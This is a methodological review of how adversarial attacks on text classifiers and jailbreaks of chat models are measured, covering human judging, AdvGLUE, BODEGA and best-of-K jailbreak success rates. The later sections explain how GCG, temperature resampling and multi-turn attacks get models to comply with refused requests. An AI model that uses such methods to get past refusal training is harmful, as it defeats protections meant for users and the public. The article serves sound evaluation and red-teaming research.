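Papers use similarity scores to show that an altered text stays close to its original, but these scores are almost useless for predicting how suspicious people find the altered text. Tonni and colleagues tested 11 of them, including BLEU, METEOR and several versions of BERTScore, and found correlations with human suspicion ratings ranging from −0.14 to 0.02.

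A model trained on the human ratings did better. Tonni and colleagues combined a version of BERT, which used only the text, with a second model that used 322 numbers per text, including the share of words changed, word vectors, grammar-checker results and a suspicion rating from GPT-4. The combined predictions correlated with the human ratings at 0.515, accounting for about a quarter of their variation. The judges agreed so little that even a perfect model couldn't have come close to a correlation of 1. GPT-4's ratings were useful as an input, but on their own they identified computer-altered texts better than they predicted which texts people would suspect.

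The researchers then made TextFooler reject any text whose predicted suspicion was above 2.5. They compared 23 of the resulting texts with TextFooler's ordinary versions. In 18 of the 23 pairs, most of the five judges thought the constrained version was more likely to be written by a human, a result that would occur by chance about 1% of the time. The average suspicion rating fell from 2.61 to 2.26.

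This result is promising, but it comes from a small and unusual group of texts, since the researchers started from those with high predicted suspicion and kept only cases where the constraint could help. The surveys also asked only about suspicion. In the larger survey, people suspected BAE's texts less than those from most other attacks but could hardly tell which label the texts should have. This suggests that an attack optimised for believable text could get better ratings by drifting further from the original meaning.

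### Correcting a success rate with human judgements

A useful human study needs unaltered texts as a baseline, a measure of agreement and enough texts. For a share p of n texts, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √( p(1 − p) / n )

If people accept 90% of 50 texts, the margin is 8.3 points. It falls to 5.9 with 100 texts and 2.9 with 400. Collecting more answers per text helps less, because answers about the same text tend to resemble each other. With m judges for each of n texts, and a correlation of ρ between two judges' answers, the answers are worth only

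n × m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. If ρ is 0.3, ten answers for each of 100 texts are worth about 270, not 1,000.

Researchers can then discount the reported success rate. If people accept a share a of the successful altered texts and a share b of the originals, then

corrected success rate = reported success rate × a / b

Dividing by b avoids blaming the attack for mistakes that people also make on ordinary text, but it assumes that people make those mistakes equally often on altered text.

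Imagine that attack A succeeds on 80% of texts and attack B on 76%. Judges see 200 randomly chosen successful texts from each attack, mixed with 200 originals. They accept 75% of A's texts, 85% of B's and 94% of the originals. The corrected success rates are 63.8% for A and 68.7% for B, which reverses the ranking. But the margin of error for the difference is about 6.5 points, larger than the 4.9-point gap, so even 200 texts per attack can't establish which is better. With three judges per text, the study would need 1,800 answers and cost $234 at the 13 cents per text that Tonni and colleagues paid. That is a modest cost for a paper whose main claim is a difference of a few points in success rate.

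The criterion people use to accept an example matters even more. The next table shows the formula applied to TextFooler's 86.6% success rate against BERT on MR. The corrections are rough because the first and third use ratings of texts from other victim models and data sets.

| What readers must accept | Altered texts | Originals | Corrected success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The text has its original label (Dyrmishi and colleagues) | 85.9% | 88.8% | 84% |
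| The text is unaltered (Morris and colleagues) | 43.0% | 81.4% | 46% |
| Every replacement preserves the meaning (Hauser and colleagues) | about 4% | no baseline | about 3% |

TextFooler's success rate hardly needs correcting if the aim is to find out whether BERT misjudges sentiment. It falls by almost half if an attacker has to avoid suspicion, and to almost nothing if every replacement has to preserve the meaning of the original word. The last figure depends on Hauser and colleagues' formula, so all the doubts about that formula apply to it too.

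When an attacker needs a text to keep its label and also escape suspicion, separate averages for the two conditions don't show how often a text meets both. In Dyrmishi and colleagues' survey, 85.9% of TextFooler's texts kept their label and 38.5% escaped suspicion, so the share that did both could be anywhere from 24.4% to 38.5%. The same participants answered both questions about the same texts, so the researchers could have counted these cases directly.

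## Test sets and contests that rely on human writers and screeners

In the surveys above, people rated texts that an algorithm had already produced. Other researchers involve people earlier, to write the adversarial examples or to screen them before testing a model on them. Both designs remove many bad texts, but they also influence which texts remain, and therefore what a score on them means.

### People as attackers

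A person can tell whether a synonym fits a sentence, so people might find good adversarial examples that algorithms miss. *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* tested this with 43 Mechanical Turk workers, who each altered four IMDB reviews to try to fool RoBERTa, a successor to BERT. Technical errors ruined two reviews, leaving 170. The workers could replace words but not add or delete any. A web page coloured the words by their influence on the prediction and showed the new prediction after every change. Workers had to submit at least 15 versions of each review.

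In a practice round with no rules about meaning or grammar, the workers fooled the model on 86% of reviews. When they had to preserve both, their success rate fell to 48.8%, and academics with NLP experience did even worse. The four reviews took an average of 111 minutes.

The study ran four algorithms on the same reviews and asked other people to rate the sentiment and naturalness of every version from 1 to 5. The third column of figures below is the product of the first two. It is approximate because the study left out texts with a sentiment rating of exactly 3.

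| Attacker | Success rate | Successes that kept the sentiment | Both | Drop in naturalness | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48.8% | 58% | 28% | 0.50 | 10.9 |
| GeneticAttack (faster version) | 38.2% | 86% | 33% | −0.16 | 3,558 |
| BAE | 43.0% | 82% | 35% | 0.20 | 293 |
| TextFooler | 99.4% | 93% | 92% | 0.67 | 515 |
| PSO | 100% | 82% | 82% | 0.17 | 140,956 |

Human workers beat GeneticAttack and BAE on raw success rate, but not when attacks must also preserve the review's sentiment, although the three are too close to rank with only 170 reviews. Workers can make a classifier call a negative review positive by making the review itself more positive. Their failed attempts preserved the sentiment 90% of the time, far more often than their successful ones.

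The successful texts written by people did not differ significantly in naturalness from those generated by any algorithm. But that comparison includes only texts that kept their sentiment, about 48 of them written by people, and its margins of error are too wide to rule out moderate differences.

The study's main claim is that people are far more efficient, using 10.9 queries per text. That figure excludes the queries used to colour the words, whereas TextFooler's 515 include those used to rank words. Colouring an average IMDB review once takes about 215 queries, which would bring the human total to about 226, not far below BAE's 293. If the page recalculated the colours after every change, the total would exceed 2,000.

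A follow-up paper, *Identifying Human Strategies for Generating Word-Level Adversarial Examples* (Mozes, Kleinberg and Griffin, 2022), examined which words people had chosen, using only texts that had kept their sentiment. People and algorithms all tended to pick rarer words than the originals, but people did so least. Their replacements were typically 1.8 times rarer, compared with 12 times for TextFooler's. Measured by word vectors, people's replacements were also closer in meaning to the original words than those of every algorithm except GeneticAttack. However, the replacements in people's successful texts were further from the originals than those in their failed ones (an average cosine distance of 0.52 against 0.44).

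Mozes and colleagues also found that people replaced emotionally loaded words more often than the algorithms did, but only the difference from BAE was statistically significant. All these results come from the same 170 film reviews.

### Screening the output of algorithms

In *Adversarial GLUE*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) used algorithms to write most of the examples and people to screen them. Their test set, AdvGLUE, is an adversarial version of five tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of language tests. The tasks are to classify the sentiment of film-review sentences (SST-2), judge whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same (QQP), recognise entailment (MNLI and RTE), and judge whether a sentence answers a question (QNLI).

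The attacks included TextFooler, TextBugger, BERT-Attack and PSO, and ran against three models: a BERT, a RoBERTa and a group of RoBERTas voting together. To enter the test set, an altered text had to meet four conditions:

- It fooled all three models, including the two that the attack had not targeted.
- A word-level attack had changed at most 15% of its words. For attacks that rewrite whole sentences, the versions with the highest BERTScore went through.
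- At least four of five crowd workers gave it the same label.
- That label was the original one.

The workers had first passed a test on 20 ordinary examples. This table follows the successful texts from the five word-level attacks through the filters:

| Task | Did not fool all three models | Too many words changed | Rejected by people | Kept | Rejected by people, as a share of what they saw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
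| SST-2 | 61.5% | 16.0% | 12.0% | 10.4% | 53% |
| QQP | 50.7% | 34.0% | 10.3% | 5.0% | 68% |
| QNLI | 63.6% | 18.6% | 12.5% | 5.4% | 70% |
| RTE | 56.0% | 21.4% | 13.1% | 9.5% | 58% |
| MNLI | 41.4% | 39.4% | 13.6% | 5.6% | 71% |

The paper's abstract attributes the loss of around 90% of examples to changed meanings and misled annotators. The table contradicts this, because most of the discarded texts never reached a human judge. A text that fools BERT but not RoBERTa may still be a valid adversarial example against BERT.

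People did reject more than half of what they saw, which is still a poor result for the attacks. Part of it comes from the strict agreement rule, though. On ordinary MNLI pairs, the qualified workers were right 80.4% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least four of five give the right label is

0.804⁵ + 5 × 0.804⁴ × 0.196 ≈ 0.75

so about a quarter of unaltered pairs would fail too.

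The rejection rate also depends on the kind of attack. On MNLI, people rejected 78% of the TextFooler texts they saw but only 35% of those from TextBugger, which at this stage relied on misspellings.

All the filters together cut TextFooler's success rate on SST-2 from 95.4% to 9.0%. People accepted 37% of the TextFooler texts that reached them on that task. If they had accepted the same share of all its successes, the corrected rate would be about 35%. That figure may be too high, because the texts with many changed words were probably worse. It may instead be too low, for a reason explained below that involves the first filter. Either way, the 9.0% does not estimate how often TextFooler produces a valid example.

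Of the 4,978 texts in the final test set, 1,760 did not go through this screening. They include sentences with a random web address or "and true is true" added, and examples that people wrote for earlier test sets. Wang and colleagues consider these texts valid by definition or because of earlier annotation. The models they tested did worst on some of these unscreened texts, such as those from ANLI, a set of entailment pairs that people wrote to fool a model.

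| Model | GLUE | AdvGLUE | TextFooler texts only | ANLI pairs only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 85.8 | 33.7 | 42.0 | 13.5 |
| ELECTRA | 93.2 | 41.7 | 43.1 | 26.9 |
| RoBERTa | 91.4 | 50.2 | 56.5 | 16.6 |
| T5 | 90.4 | 56.8 | 60.0 | 17.1 |
| ALBERT | 91.9 | 59.2 | 66.7 | 26.9 |
| DeBERTa | 92.7 | 60.9 | 65.1 | 22.8 |

In 2021, AdvGLUE separated models much more clearly than GLUE did. Wang and colleagues call two defensive training methods, SMART and FreeLB, particularly helpful for RoBERTa, but they raised its average score on AdvGLUE by only 3.5 and 0.3 points, respectively, and SMART lowered BERT's by 3.4.

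### A contest with two opposite rankings

Screening gives each text a yes or no. Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion (2023), in *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment*, prefer a graded score, because they see no easy way to choose a similarity threshold that guarantees an unchanged label. They ask how many words an attacker can swap in a real news item before it stops being credible. Their framework, BODEGA, tests attacks on classifiers that look for propaganda, rumours, false claims and heavily partisan news. It scores each altered text as

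BODEGA score = confusion × semantic similarity × character similarity

Confusion is 1 if the classifier changes its answer and 0 if not. Semantic similarity comes from BLEURT, a model trained to compare sentences, and runs from 0 to 1. Character similarity is 1 minus the ratio of single-character edits to the length of the longer text. The attack's overall score is the average over all texts, including those on which it fails.

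One propaganda sentence in Przybyła and colleagues' data begins "Despite the hysteria of the left". After trying 26 versions, BERT-Attack changed "Despite" to "Given", which changed the classifier's prediction. Six edits in 131 characters give a character similarity of 0.95. If BLEURT gave the pair 0.90, the score would be 1 × 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.86. Przybyła and colleagues consider this a good adversarial example. The sentence still uses loaded language, so its label is still correct, but it now presents the hysteria as a reason instead of an obstacle.

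Like the sum that Michel and colleagues proposed for translation, multiplication has the drawback that success on one factor can make up for failure on another. An attack that always fools the classifier with texts that have a similarity of 0.5 scores the same as one that fools it half the time with texts identical in meaning and nearly identical in spelling.

*Overview of the CLEF-2024 CheckThat! Lab Task 6* (Przybyła, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest in which six teams attacked three classifiers on five tasks, producing 53,544 altered texts. The organisers ranked the teams by average BODEGA score. They then drew 100 successful examples per team from one of the 15 combinations of task and classifier, the fact-checking task with a RoBERTa trained to resist attacks. One organiser and one participant judged whether each text had kept its meaning, changed it or become nonsense, and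 a third person settled disagreements.

The first column of figures below covers the whole contest, and the others cover only the combination that people judged. The last column is the success rate multiplied by the share of texts that kept their meaning.

| Team | Main changes | Average score, whole contest | Score | Success rate | Meaning kept | Success with meaning kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
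| OpenFact | replaced words | 0.75 | 0.80 | 100% | 11% | 11% |
| TextTrojaners | replaced or removed words | 0.71 | 0.82 | 100% | 7% | 7% |
| TurQUaz | split words, look-alike characters | 0.49 | 0.71 | 100% | 62% | 62% |
| Palöri | replaced words | 0.48 | 0.66 | 100% | 14% | 14% |
| MMU_NLP | look-alike characters, replaced words | 0.38 | 0.51 | 68% | 96% | 65% |
| SINAI | look-alike characters | 0.35 | 0.44 | 50% | 99% | 50% |

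The two rankings are almost exact opposites. The contest's winner kept the meaning in 11 of 100 texts, and the team in last place kept it in 99. The disagreement is largely due to BLEURT, which gave TextTrojaners an average similarity of 0.84 and MMU_NLP only 0.78, although people accepted 7% of TextTrojaners' texts and 96% of MMU_NLP's. Changing a year or place name hardly affects the similarity of two sentences but can make a true claim false.

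The manual ranking covers only successful texts, so it doesn't reflect how often an attack works. Multiplying each attack's success rate by its manual score puts MMU_NLP first, at 65%, and drops SINAI to third. TurQUaz is second, but the gap between it and MMU_NLP is too small to be reliable with only 100 texts. The judges also didn't rate how suspicious the texts looked, although Przybyła and colleagues acknowledge that readers may refuse to engage with a message full of oddly shaped letters.

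Small changes also harm meaning most in fact checking, so the word-replacement attacks may have preserved more meaning in long partisan articles. The contest's overall ranking could be less wrong than this one combination suggests, but the organisers have no human judgements for the other 14 combinations.

The published data set of judgements, *CLEF2024 InCrediblAE Manual Evaluation Dataset*, lists 680 final labels, but the overview describes 600 pairs. The text kept its meaning in 47% of the 680 labels and 48% of the 600 pairs, so the discrepancy hardly affects the result.

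### A framework that uses the size of the change

Using human judges to test every new model is too slow and expensive. In *From Adversarial Arms Race to Model-centric Evaluation*, Chen and colleagues propose an automatic procedure that they hope will still limit the number of invalid texts. Their human annotators had found that only 20.0% to 31.5% of the texts from three kinds of attack were valid.

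The framework replaces the usual single attack with eight kinds of change, including typos, look-alike characters, synonyms, new sentence structures and irrelevant additions. For each kind, it creates at least 100 altered versions of every text at each of several degrees of change. It then reports the average accuracy over all the versions and the worst-case accuracy, which counts a text as correct only if the model gets every version right. With malicious typos at the smallest degree, 0.05, RoBERTa's average accuracy on SST-2 was 90.1% and its worst-case accuracy was 35.5%. Average accuracy is more relevant to ordinary users who mistype, and worst-case accuracy to someone who keeps trying to fool the model.

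To allow for invalid texts, the framework gives less weight to larger changes. It combines the accuracies θ₁ to θₙ, ordered from the largest degree of change to the smallest, by starting with V₁ = θ₁ and repeating

Vₜ = β × Vₜ₋₁ + (1 − β) × θₜ

With β = 0.5, the smallest degree gets half of the weight in the final score, the next gets a quarter, and so on. The worst-case accuracies for typos are 35.5%, 13.5% and 2.1% at the three smallest degrees and below 0.5% after that, so the final score is 0.5 × 35.5 + 0.25 × 13.5 + 0.125 × 2.1 + … ≈ 21.4.

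In Chen and colleagues' formula, a smaller β puts less emphasis on heavily altered texts, but they describe the effect as the reverse and recommend a smaller β for high-stakes uses. With β = 0.2, the smallest changes would supply 80% of the score, so anyone who followed the advice would get a more lenient test.

The framework makes tests of different models more comparable because every model faces the same attacks, with the same degrees of change and the same attacker access. But it still relies on an automatic measure to judge whether a text is valid. In Chen and colleagues' human check, the degree of change tracked validity better than sentence similarity, grammar errors or fluency did, though this is only a tendency. One of their examples of an invalid text changes "I love the way" to "I hate the way", which reverses the sentiment by changing one word in 22, or less than 5%. They call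 their strategy an approximation. It gives less weight to large changes as a group, but it can't remove a particular invalid text, which a human screener could do.

### Selection effects and ageing

Human screening can make a test set's labels reliable, but it can't make the remaining texts representative, because the other filters have already selected them for a different quality.

AdvGLUE's requirement that a text fool three models can raise the share of texts whose true label has changed. Suppose an attack produces 100 texts that fool one model, and 20 of these have really changed their label. Other models will tend to "fail" on those 20 too, because the correct prediction no longer matches the original label. If 90% of the 20 and 30% of the remaining 80 fool the other two models, 18 changed texts and 24 valid ones remain. The share of bad texts has risen from 20% to 43% before any person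 sees them, and 56 valid examples have been lost. This effect could explain part of the high rejection rates in AdvGLUE, and it is also why the 35% estimate for TextFooler may be too low.

The filters also make the gap between people and models look larger than it is. Wang and colleagues report human accuracy of 85% to 92% across tasks on the screened texts, while no model's AdvGLUE average exceeded 61%. The human figure is how often one randomly chosen annotator matches the majority. At least four of five annotators agreed on every text in the set, so the expected figure can't fall below 80%. Because texts were selected for human agreement and model failure, a gap would appear even if people and models were equally reliable on the full range of altered texts.

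The choice of screening models also affects the scores. By construction, the three models used in the screening would score zero on the screened texts. Another BERT, trained with a different random seed, got 42.0% of the TextFooler texts right. It may be no more robust than the BERT used for screening and may just make some different mistakes. Wang and colleagues consider whether a model could top the ranking this way. They reply that ELECTRA, which wasn't used in the screening, scored lower than RoBERTa, which was. That shows the examples can transfer to a new model, but T5, ALBERT and DeBERTa weren't used either, and all three scored higher than RoBERTa. The data can't show how much of their lead comes from robustness and how much from being different from the screening models.

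This problem grows as models change. AdvGLUE's texts exploit weaknesses that BERT and RoBERTa shared in 2021, so a high score from a current model would mainly show that it no longer has those weaknesses. An attack aimed at the new model might still succeed easily. The 2021 scores also can't be used to judge whether the set still distinguishes between models, since today's models are much stronger. *A Survey on Large Language Model Benchmarks* (2025) cites AdvGLUE for the large drops it revealed in "state-of-the-art models", but those drops were measured on models from the generation of BERT and DeBERTa.

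Some researchers now use a successor, AdvGLUE++, which contains texts from TextFooler, TextBugger, PSO and other attacks. *Decomposed Trust* (2025), a study of compressed language models, uses it to measure robustness as accuracy on ordinary texts minus accuracy on altered ones. This difference favours weak models, as does a success rate calculated over the whole test set, so it can shrink simply because compression has made a model worse at the ordinary task.

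Older test sets may also have leaked into the training data of newer models. AdvGLUE keeps its test labels hidden, but most of its texts are altered versions of public GLUE examples. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) tested eight large language models for signs of such leakage with damaged GLUE and ANLI examples, for instance ones with every noun deleted or the words shuffled. They found no link between a model's exposure to a benchmark and its robustness to the damage. Their strongest evidence comes from 368 new, human-validated examples that none of the models could have seen.

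They conclude that models cope with such damage because the data sets contain shortcuts, clues to the right label that remain when the sentence no longer makes sense. A model that can label a sentence pair without its nouns may not need to understand the intact pair either. New examples would therefore prevent leakage but not necessarily shortcuts, and human screeners who only check whether a label is correct have no reason to notice shortcuts.

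## How the number of attempts changes jailbreak success rates

The attacks described so far must alter a text without changing its correct label. Attacks on chat models don't involve a correct label. A jailbreak is a prompt or setting that gets a language model to comply with a request it is trained to refuse, such as a request for help with a phishing website. A judge, which can be a person, a list of refusal phrases or another model, determines whether the response counts as compliance.

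Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, explain why the old limits on attacks don't apply to jailbreaks. Those limits were meant to keep the correct answer the same, but a harmful response is unacceptable whatever the prompt, so an attacker may submit any text. "Harmful" also has no formal definition.

A classifier normally gives the same text the same label every time, so an attacker gains nothing by resubmitting it. A chat model, however, usually chooses its words partly at random, so it can refuse a prompt on one attempt and comply on the next. Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Jailbreak Evaluation*, point out that researchers have kept the yes-or-no measure that suited classifiers, although a single response is only one of many the model could have produced.

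Researchers draw one response per request in a one-shot test, and K responses in a best-of-K test, where a request counts as a success if any response complies. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, call the term "attack success rate" misleading because the figure is a share of requests, not of attempts. Suppose an attack makes 50 attempts on each of 100 requests and succeeds exactly once on 80 of them. Its best-of-50 success rate is 80%, although only 1.6% of its attempts worked.

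### When two success rates are comparable

Chouldechova and colleagues use a clinical trial to illustrate the problem. After three years, 65% of patients on a new treatment are alive, compared with 40% on the standard one. These figures describe the patients in the trial, but a claim that the new treatment is better also uses them to estimate survival in a wider population that includes future patients. The claim also assumes that three-year survival is a good measure of "better", leaving aside side effects and cost.

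Suppose the researchers had measured survival after two years for the new treatment but after three for the standard one. With either treatment, more patients are alive after two years than after three, so neither a larger trial nor a significance test could make the comparison fair.

An attack success rate estimates the probability that an attack succeeds on a harmful request drawn from some population, under particular conditions and by a particular definition of success. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that two rates are comparable if they meet two conditions. The first, conceptual coherence, is that it makes sense to compare the quantities they estimate. The second, measurement validity, is that each rate estimates its quantity accurately, which fails if the judge makes mistakes or the "harmful" requests are harmless. Comparing a one-shot rate with a best-of-K rate violates the first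 condition, however good the judge is.

### Many attempts at a small chance

If one attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, all K of them fail with probability (1 − p)^K, so

P(at least one success in K attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)^K

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds rises to 39% with 50 attempts and 98% with 392 (1 − 0.99³⁹² ≈ 0.98), even though the attack is no more effective per attempt.

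Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, warn that the formula may not describe attacks that learn from earlier attempts, or sets of requests that differ in difficulty. To see how much difficulty matters, suppose the average one-shot success rate is 20%. If every request has a 20% chance of success on each attempt, the best-of-49 rate is above 99.99%, but if a fifth of the requests always work and the rest never do, it stays at 20%. Real sets of requests fall somewhere in between, so converting a one-shot rate into a best-of-K rate requires knowing how the chances vary across requests.

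### Generation Exploitation and GCG

The main example in Chouldechova and colleagues' paper is a published comparison of two attacks on Llama 2 13B Chat. GCG searches for a string of characters to add to the request. Generation Exploitation keeps the request unchanged and varies the settings that control how the model picks its words, such as the temperature. Raising the temperature makes unlikely words more likely. Huang and colleagues, who introduced Generation Exploitation, reported a success rate of 89% for it and 31% for GCG, and concluded that their attack was more effective.

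In the comparison, Generation Exploitation drew eight responses under each of 49 settings, or 392 per request. A scoring model picked the most promising response, and a classifier judged it. GCG ran 500 search steps per request and then drew a single response. The comparison is therefore between a success rate close to best-of-392 and one based on a single response.

If all requests were equally difficult, a success rate of 0.56% per response would reach 89% in 392 attempts. GCG's one-shot rate of 31% is compatible with a best-of-392 rate anywhere from 31% to almost 100%. We therefore can't tell from the published figures which attack is stronger. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer test. GCG produces a string at each of its 500 steps, so researchers could draw one response for each of 392 strings and count the attack as successful if any response succeeds.

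They also re-ran Generation Exploitation on 100 requests, drawing 49 responses per request under every setting and adding two higher temperatures, 1.5 and 2.0. On Llama 2 13B Chat, the one-shot rate stayed near 20% under most settings and changed noticeably only at the highest temperatures. This 20% rate is lower than GCG's 31%, although the two figures come from separate experiments. The best-of-49 rate rose with temperature.

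A higher temperature can raise the best-of-49 success rate without raising the average success rate per attempt, because it evens out the chances of success across requests. Many requests became less likely to succeed, but more went from almost no chance to a small one. For example, if two requests have success chances of 40% and 0% at a low temperature, and 30% and 10% at a high one, the average is 20% both times, but the best-of-49 rate rises from 50% to 99.7%.

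Huang and colleagues claimed that some settings make models more vulnerable. For the 13B model, most of the apparent effect comes from counting the best of many responses. The evidence for the claim is stronger for the smaller Llama 2 7B Chat, where the single-attempt success rate also rose with temperature.

### Resampling as a baseline

If an attack gets K attempts, the natural baseline is the unaltered request sent K times. Chu and colleagues compared 17 jailbreaks, allowing each about 50 attempts per request, but sent each unaltered request only once. Llama 2 7B Chat complied with 31% of the unaltered requests. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 requests to the same model 50 times each at a temperature of 2.0, and 83% succeeded at least once. The best of the 17 jailbreaks had scored 88%, and most of the others were below 60%.

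Chouldechova and colleagues caution that the 83% and the 88% aren't directly comparable because they used a different judge, though they expect the two judges to agree on most responses. The 83% also has a margin of error of about six points.

Success rates measured at a temperature of 2.0 are also doubtful, because a model at that setting can produce nonsense that a lenient judge accepts. Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025) tested resampling on Llama 3.1 8B in *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, using a judge designed to avoid false successes. The success rate peaked near a temperature of 1.0 and fell sharply above it as the responses became incoherent.

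Nguyen and colleagues avoided high temperatures. They sent 50 unaltered requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 100 times each at a temperature of 0.8, the default in a popular program for running such models. The success rate was 80% according to the classifier from the Generation Exploitation study, which Chouldechova and colleagues had also used. It was 50% according to a language model that followed a detailed scoring guide, and about 42% according to an informal manual check. The 83% is therefore probably too high as a measure of useful harmful answers. But none of the 50 requests succeeded when the model answered each of them once, so resampling alone still made a large difference.

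Beyer and colleagues' results show what happens when both sides get the same number of responses. These are success rates on 100 requests to Llama 3.1 8B:

| Prompt | 1 response | 50 responses | 1,000 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered request | – | 46% | 65% |
| Request after 250 steps of GCG | 37% | 79% | – |

The Generation Exploitation comparison gave the unaltered requests 50 responses and GCG only one, which makes GCG appear nine points worse than no attack at all. With 50 responses each, GCG is ahead by 33 points. A resampling baseline can expose a weak jailbreak, but here it confirms that GCG's altered prompts work better than the originals.

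### Equal budgets

Attacks that draw the same number of responses can use very different amounts of computation. Beyer and colleagues estimate that one step of GCG takes as much computation as generating 92 responses, so 250 steps take as much as generating 23,000. They therefore also compare attacks at equal computation. With the total held fixed, using less computation for the search and more for drawing responses raised success rates by up to 37 percentage points.

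They then tested whether five attacks improve their prompts as they run, by drawing 50 responses at each step and comparing the results with those from the first step. Prompts improved consistently only for GCG and, to a lesser extent, PAIR, which uses a second language model to rewrite the request. Some of the success that papers attribute to optimisation may therefore come from a good starting prompt or from the extra responses drawn along the way.

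Budgets differ even more among attacks that spread a request over a conversation. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, ran five of them on 159 harmful requests. They first used each attack's original settings, with up to 50 exchanges with the model. They then gave all five the same limits of ten exchanges, three retries per message and no restarts. These are the success rates against GPT-5:

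| Attack | Original settings | Equal limits |
|---|---|---|
| CoA | 81.1% | 45.9% |
| FITD | 71.1% | 65.4% |
| XTeaming | 56.6% | 31.8% |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2% | 15.1% |
| Crescendo | 24.1% | 24.8% |

CoA loses its lead to FITD, and ActorBreaker goes from 11 points ahead of Crescendo to 10 points behind. This test used each attack's own judge, so changes within a row are more reliable than differences between rows.

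Setting the same limits for every attack still favours the attacks that suit those limits. XTeaming restarts with a new strategy when one fails, and ActorBreaker switches between different approaches, so a ban on restarts removes part of how they work. Nguyen and colleagues found that two attacks swapped places in the ranking when they changed the number and arrangement of attempts, and recommend reporting success rates across a range of budgets.

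### The persistent attacker

Best-of-K can still be the right measure. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that a one-shot rate understates the risk, because real attackers can automate thousands of attempts and need only one to succeed. Which attack is better can also depend on the number of attempts. With one attempt each against GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that randomly changes letters and capitals did worse than ADV-LLM, a model trained to write additions to the prompt. By the 15th attempt the random attack had overtaken ADV-LLM, and after 1,000 attempts it had succeeded on 93% of requests, compared with 75% for ADV-LLM.

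Rankings of models can also change with the number of attempts. In Beyer and colleagues' tests with GCG, Gemma 3 1B looked safer than Llama 3.1 8B after one response (a jailbreak success rate of 20% against 37%) but less safe after 50 (87% against 79%). Both rankings are valid, the first for an attacker who gets one chance and the second for an attacker who can keep trying.

Testing every request 1,000 times is expensive, so Feng and colleagues predict the result from fewer attempts. Estimating each request's chance of success per attempt, p, from 100 attempts and applying 1 − (1 − p)^K can underestimate success over K attempts. A request with a 0.5% chance per attempt has a 61% probability of failing all 100. Its estimated chance would then be zero, although it would almost certainly succeed at least once in 1,000 attempts.

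Feng and colleagues instead assume that the chances across requests follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for values between 0 and 1. If S(n) is the measured success rate after n attempts, the predicted rate after a larger number N is

S(N) ≈ 1 − (1 − S(n)) × (n / N)^α

where they estimate α from the same n attempts. If 60% of requests have succeeded after 100 attempts and α is 0.3, the formula predicts 80% after 1,000. A larger α makes the success rate rise faster. (Feng and colleagues describe this effect the wrong way round in one passage.) Across 12 combinations of attack, model and judge, their predictions for 1,000 attempts were off by an average of 1.7 points, compared with 12.0 for the obvious method. The formula assumes independent attempts, so it doesn't cover attacks that learn from their failures.

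The same formula gives a rough comparison of GCG and resampling at equal computation. Beyer and colleagues' figures of 46% after 50 responses and 65% after 1,000 imply an α of about 0.14. At 23,000 responses, the predicted success rate for unaltered requests is 78%, almost the same as GCG's 79%. This is a long extrapolation from two measurements, but it suggests that GCG's 33-point lead at equal numbers of responses could largely disappear at equal computation. An attacker might still prefer GCG, since a provider could easily notice 23,000 copies of one request.

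Best-of-K also assumes that the attacker can recognise the one useful response among hundreds. Generation Exploitation addressed this by using a scoring model to choose the response. In Chouldechova and colleagues' re-run, the success rate with this method was only modestly lower than when the judge searched all the responses. A large K also gives the judge more chances to make a mistake, just as a long search gives more chances for error to a model that checks meaning.

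To test whether a jailbreak works reliably, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), in *The Great Pretender*, count a prompt as successful only if it passes all k evaluations, rather than at least one. If a prompt has a 50% chance of success on each of ten independent attempts, it has a 99.9% chance of succeeding at least once and a 0.1% chance of succeeding every time.

One study concludes that published jailbreak success rates are inflated, because moving from one evaluation to ten lowered success rates in its experiments by 12 to 24 points. The evidence is weak. The drop vanished when the randomness was removed from the judge's verdicts, so it reflects an inconsistent judge more than unreliable prompts. The test set also had only ten requests.

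### Declaring and recording the attempts

Readers can account for the number of attempts only if the paper reports it, and some attempts are easy to overlook. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, tested PAIR on Mistral-7B with three different instruction templates. With the longest search they tried, the best template succeeded on 69% of requests, but at least one of the three succeeded on 88%. They conclude that the templates work on different requests.

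But trying three templates also means making three attempts. Three runs of the best template alone could have had a success rate between 69% and 97%, depending on how its chance of success varies between requests. The experiment didn't include such repeated runs, so it can't separate the benefit of variety from the benefit of trying again.

Maple and colleagues propose that papers report the success rate under the best setting, the average success rate over all settings, and the share of requests that succeed under at least one setting. For a second attack, which teaches the model a cipher, the success rate over 36 settings was 81% at best and 16% on average, and 100% of requests succeeded under at least one setting.

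Existing terms don't reliably distinguish such figures. According to Chouldechova and colleagues, some papers use "Top-1" for the share of requests on which any attempt works, and others for the success rate of the single best template. PAIR's "Top-1" rate in this experiment could therefore be 88% or 69%.

Chouldechova and colleagues also found that papers often define the success rate ambiguously and that their released code often leaves out the code that calculates it. They had to run new experiments because the existing logs weren't detailed enough to reanalyse. If researchers keep every response, along with its request, prompt, settings and verdict, others can recalculate the success rate for any smaller number of attempts.

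## How the choice of judge changes jailbreak success rates

Two tests can use the same requests, victim model and number of attempts and still report very different success rates, because they use different judges. Jailbreak researchers use four kinds:

- A keyword judge searches the response for stock phrases of refusal, such as "I cannot help with that". If it finds none, the response counts as a success.
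- A classifier is a model that its developers have trained on labelled responses to give a yes-or-no verdict or a score.
- A rubric judge is a general-purpose language model that follows written scoring instructions.
- Human judges read the response. Studies usually take the majority or median verdict of several people.

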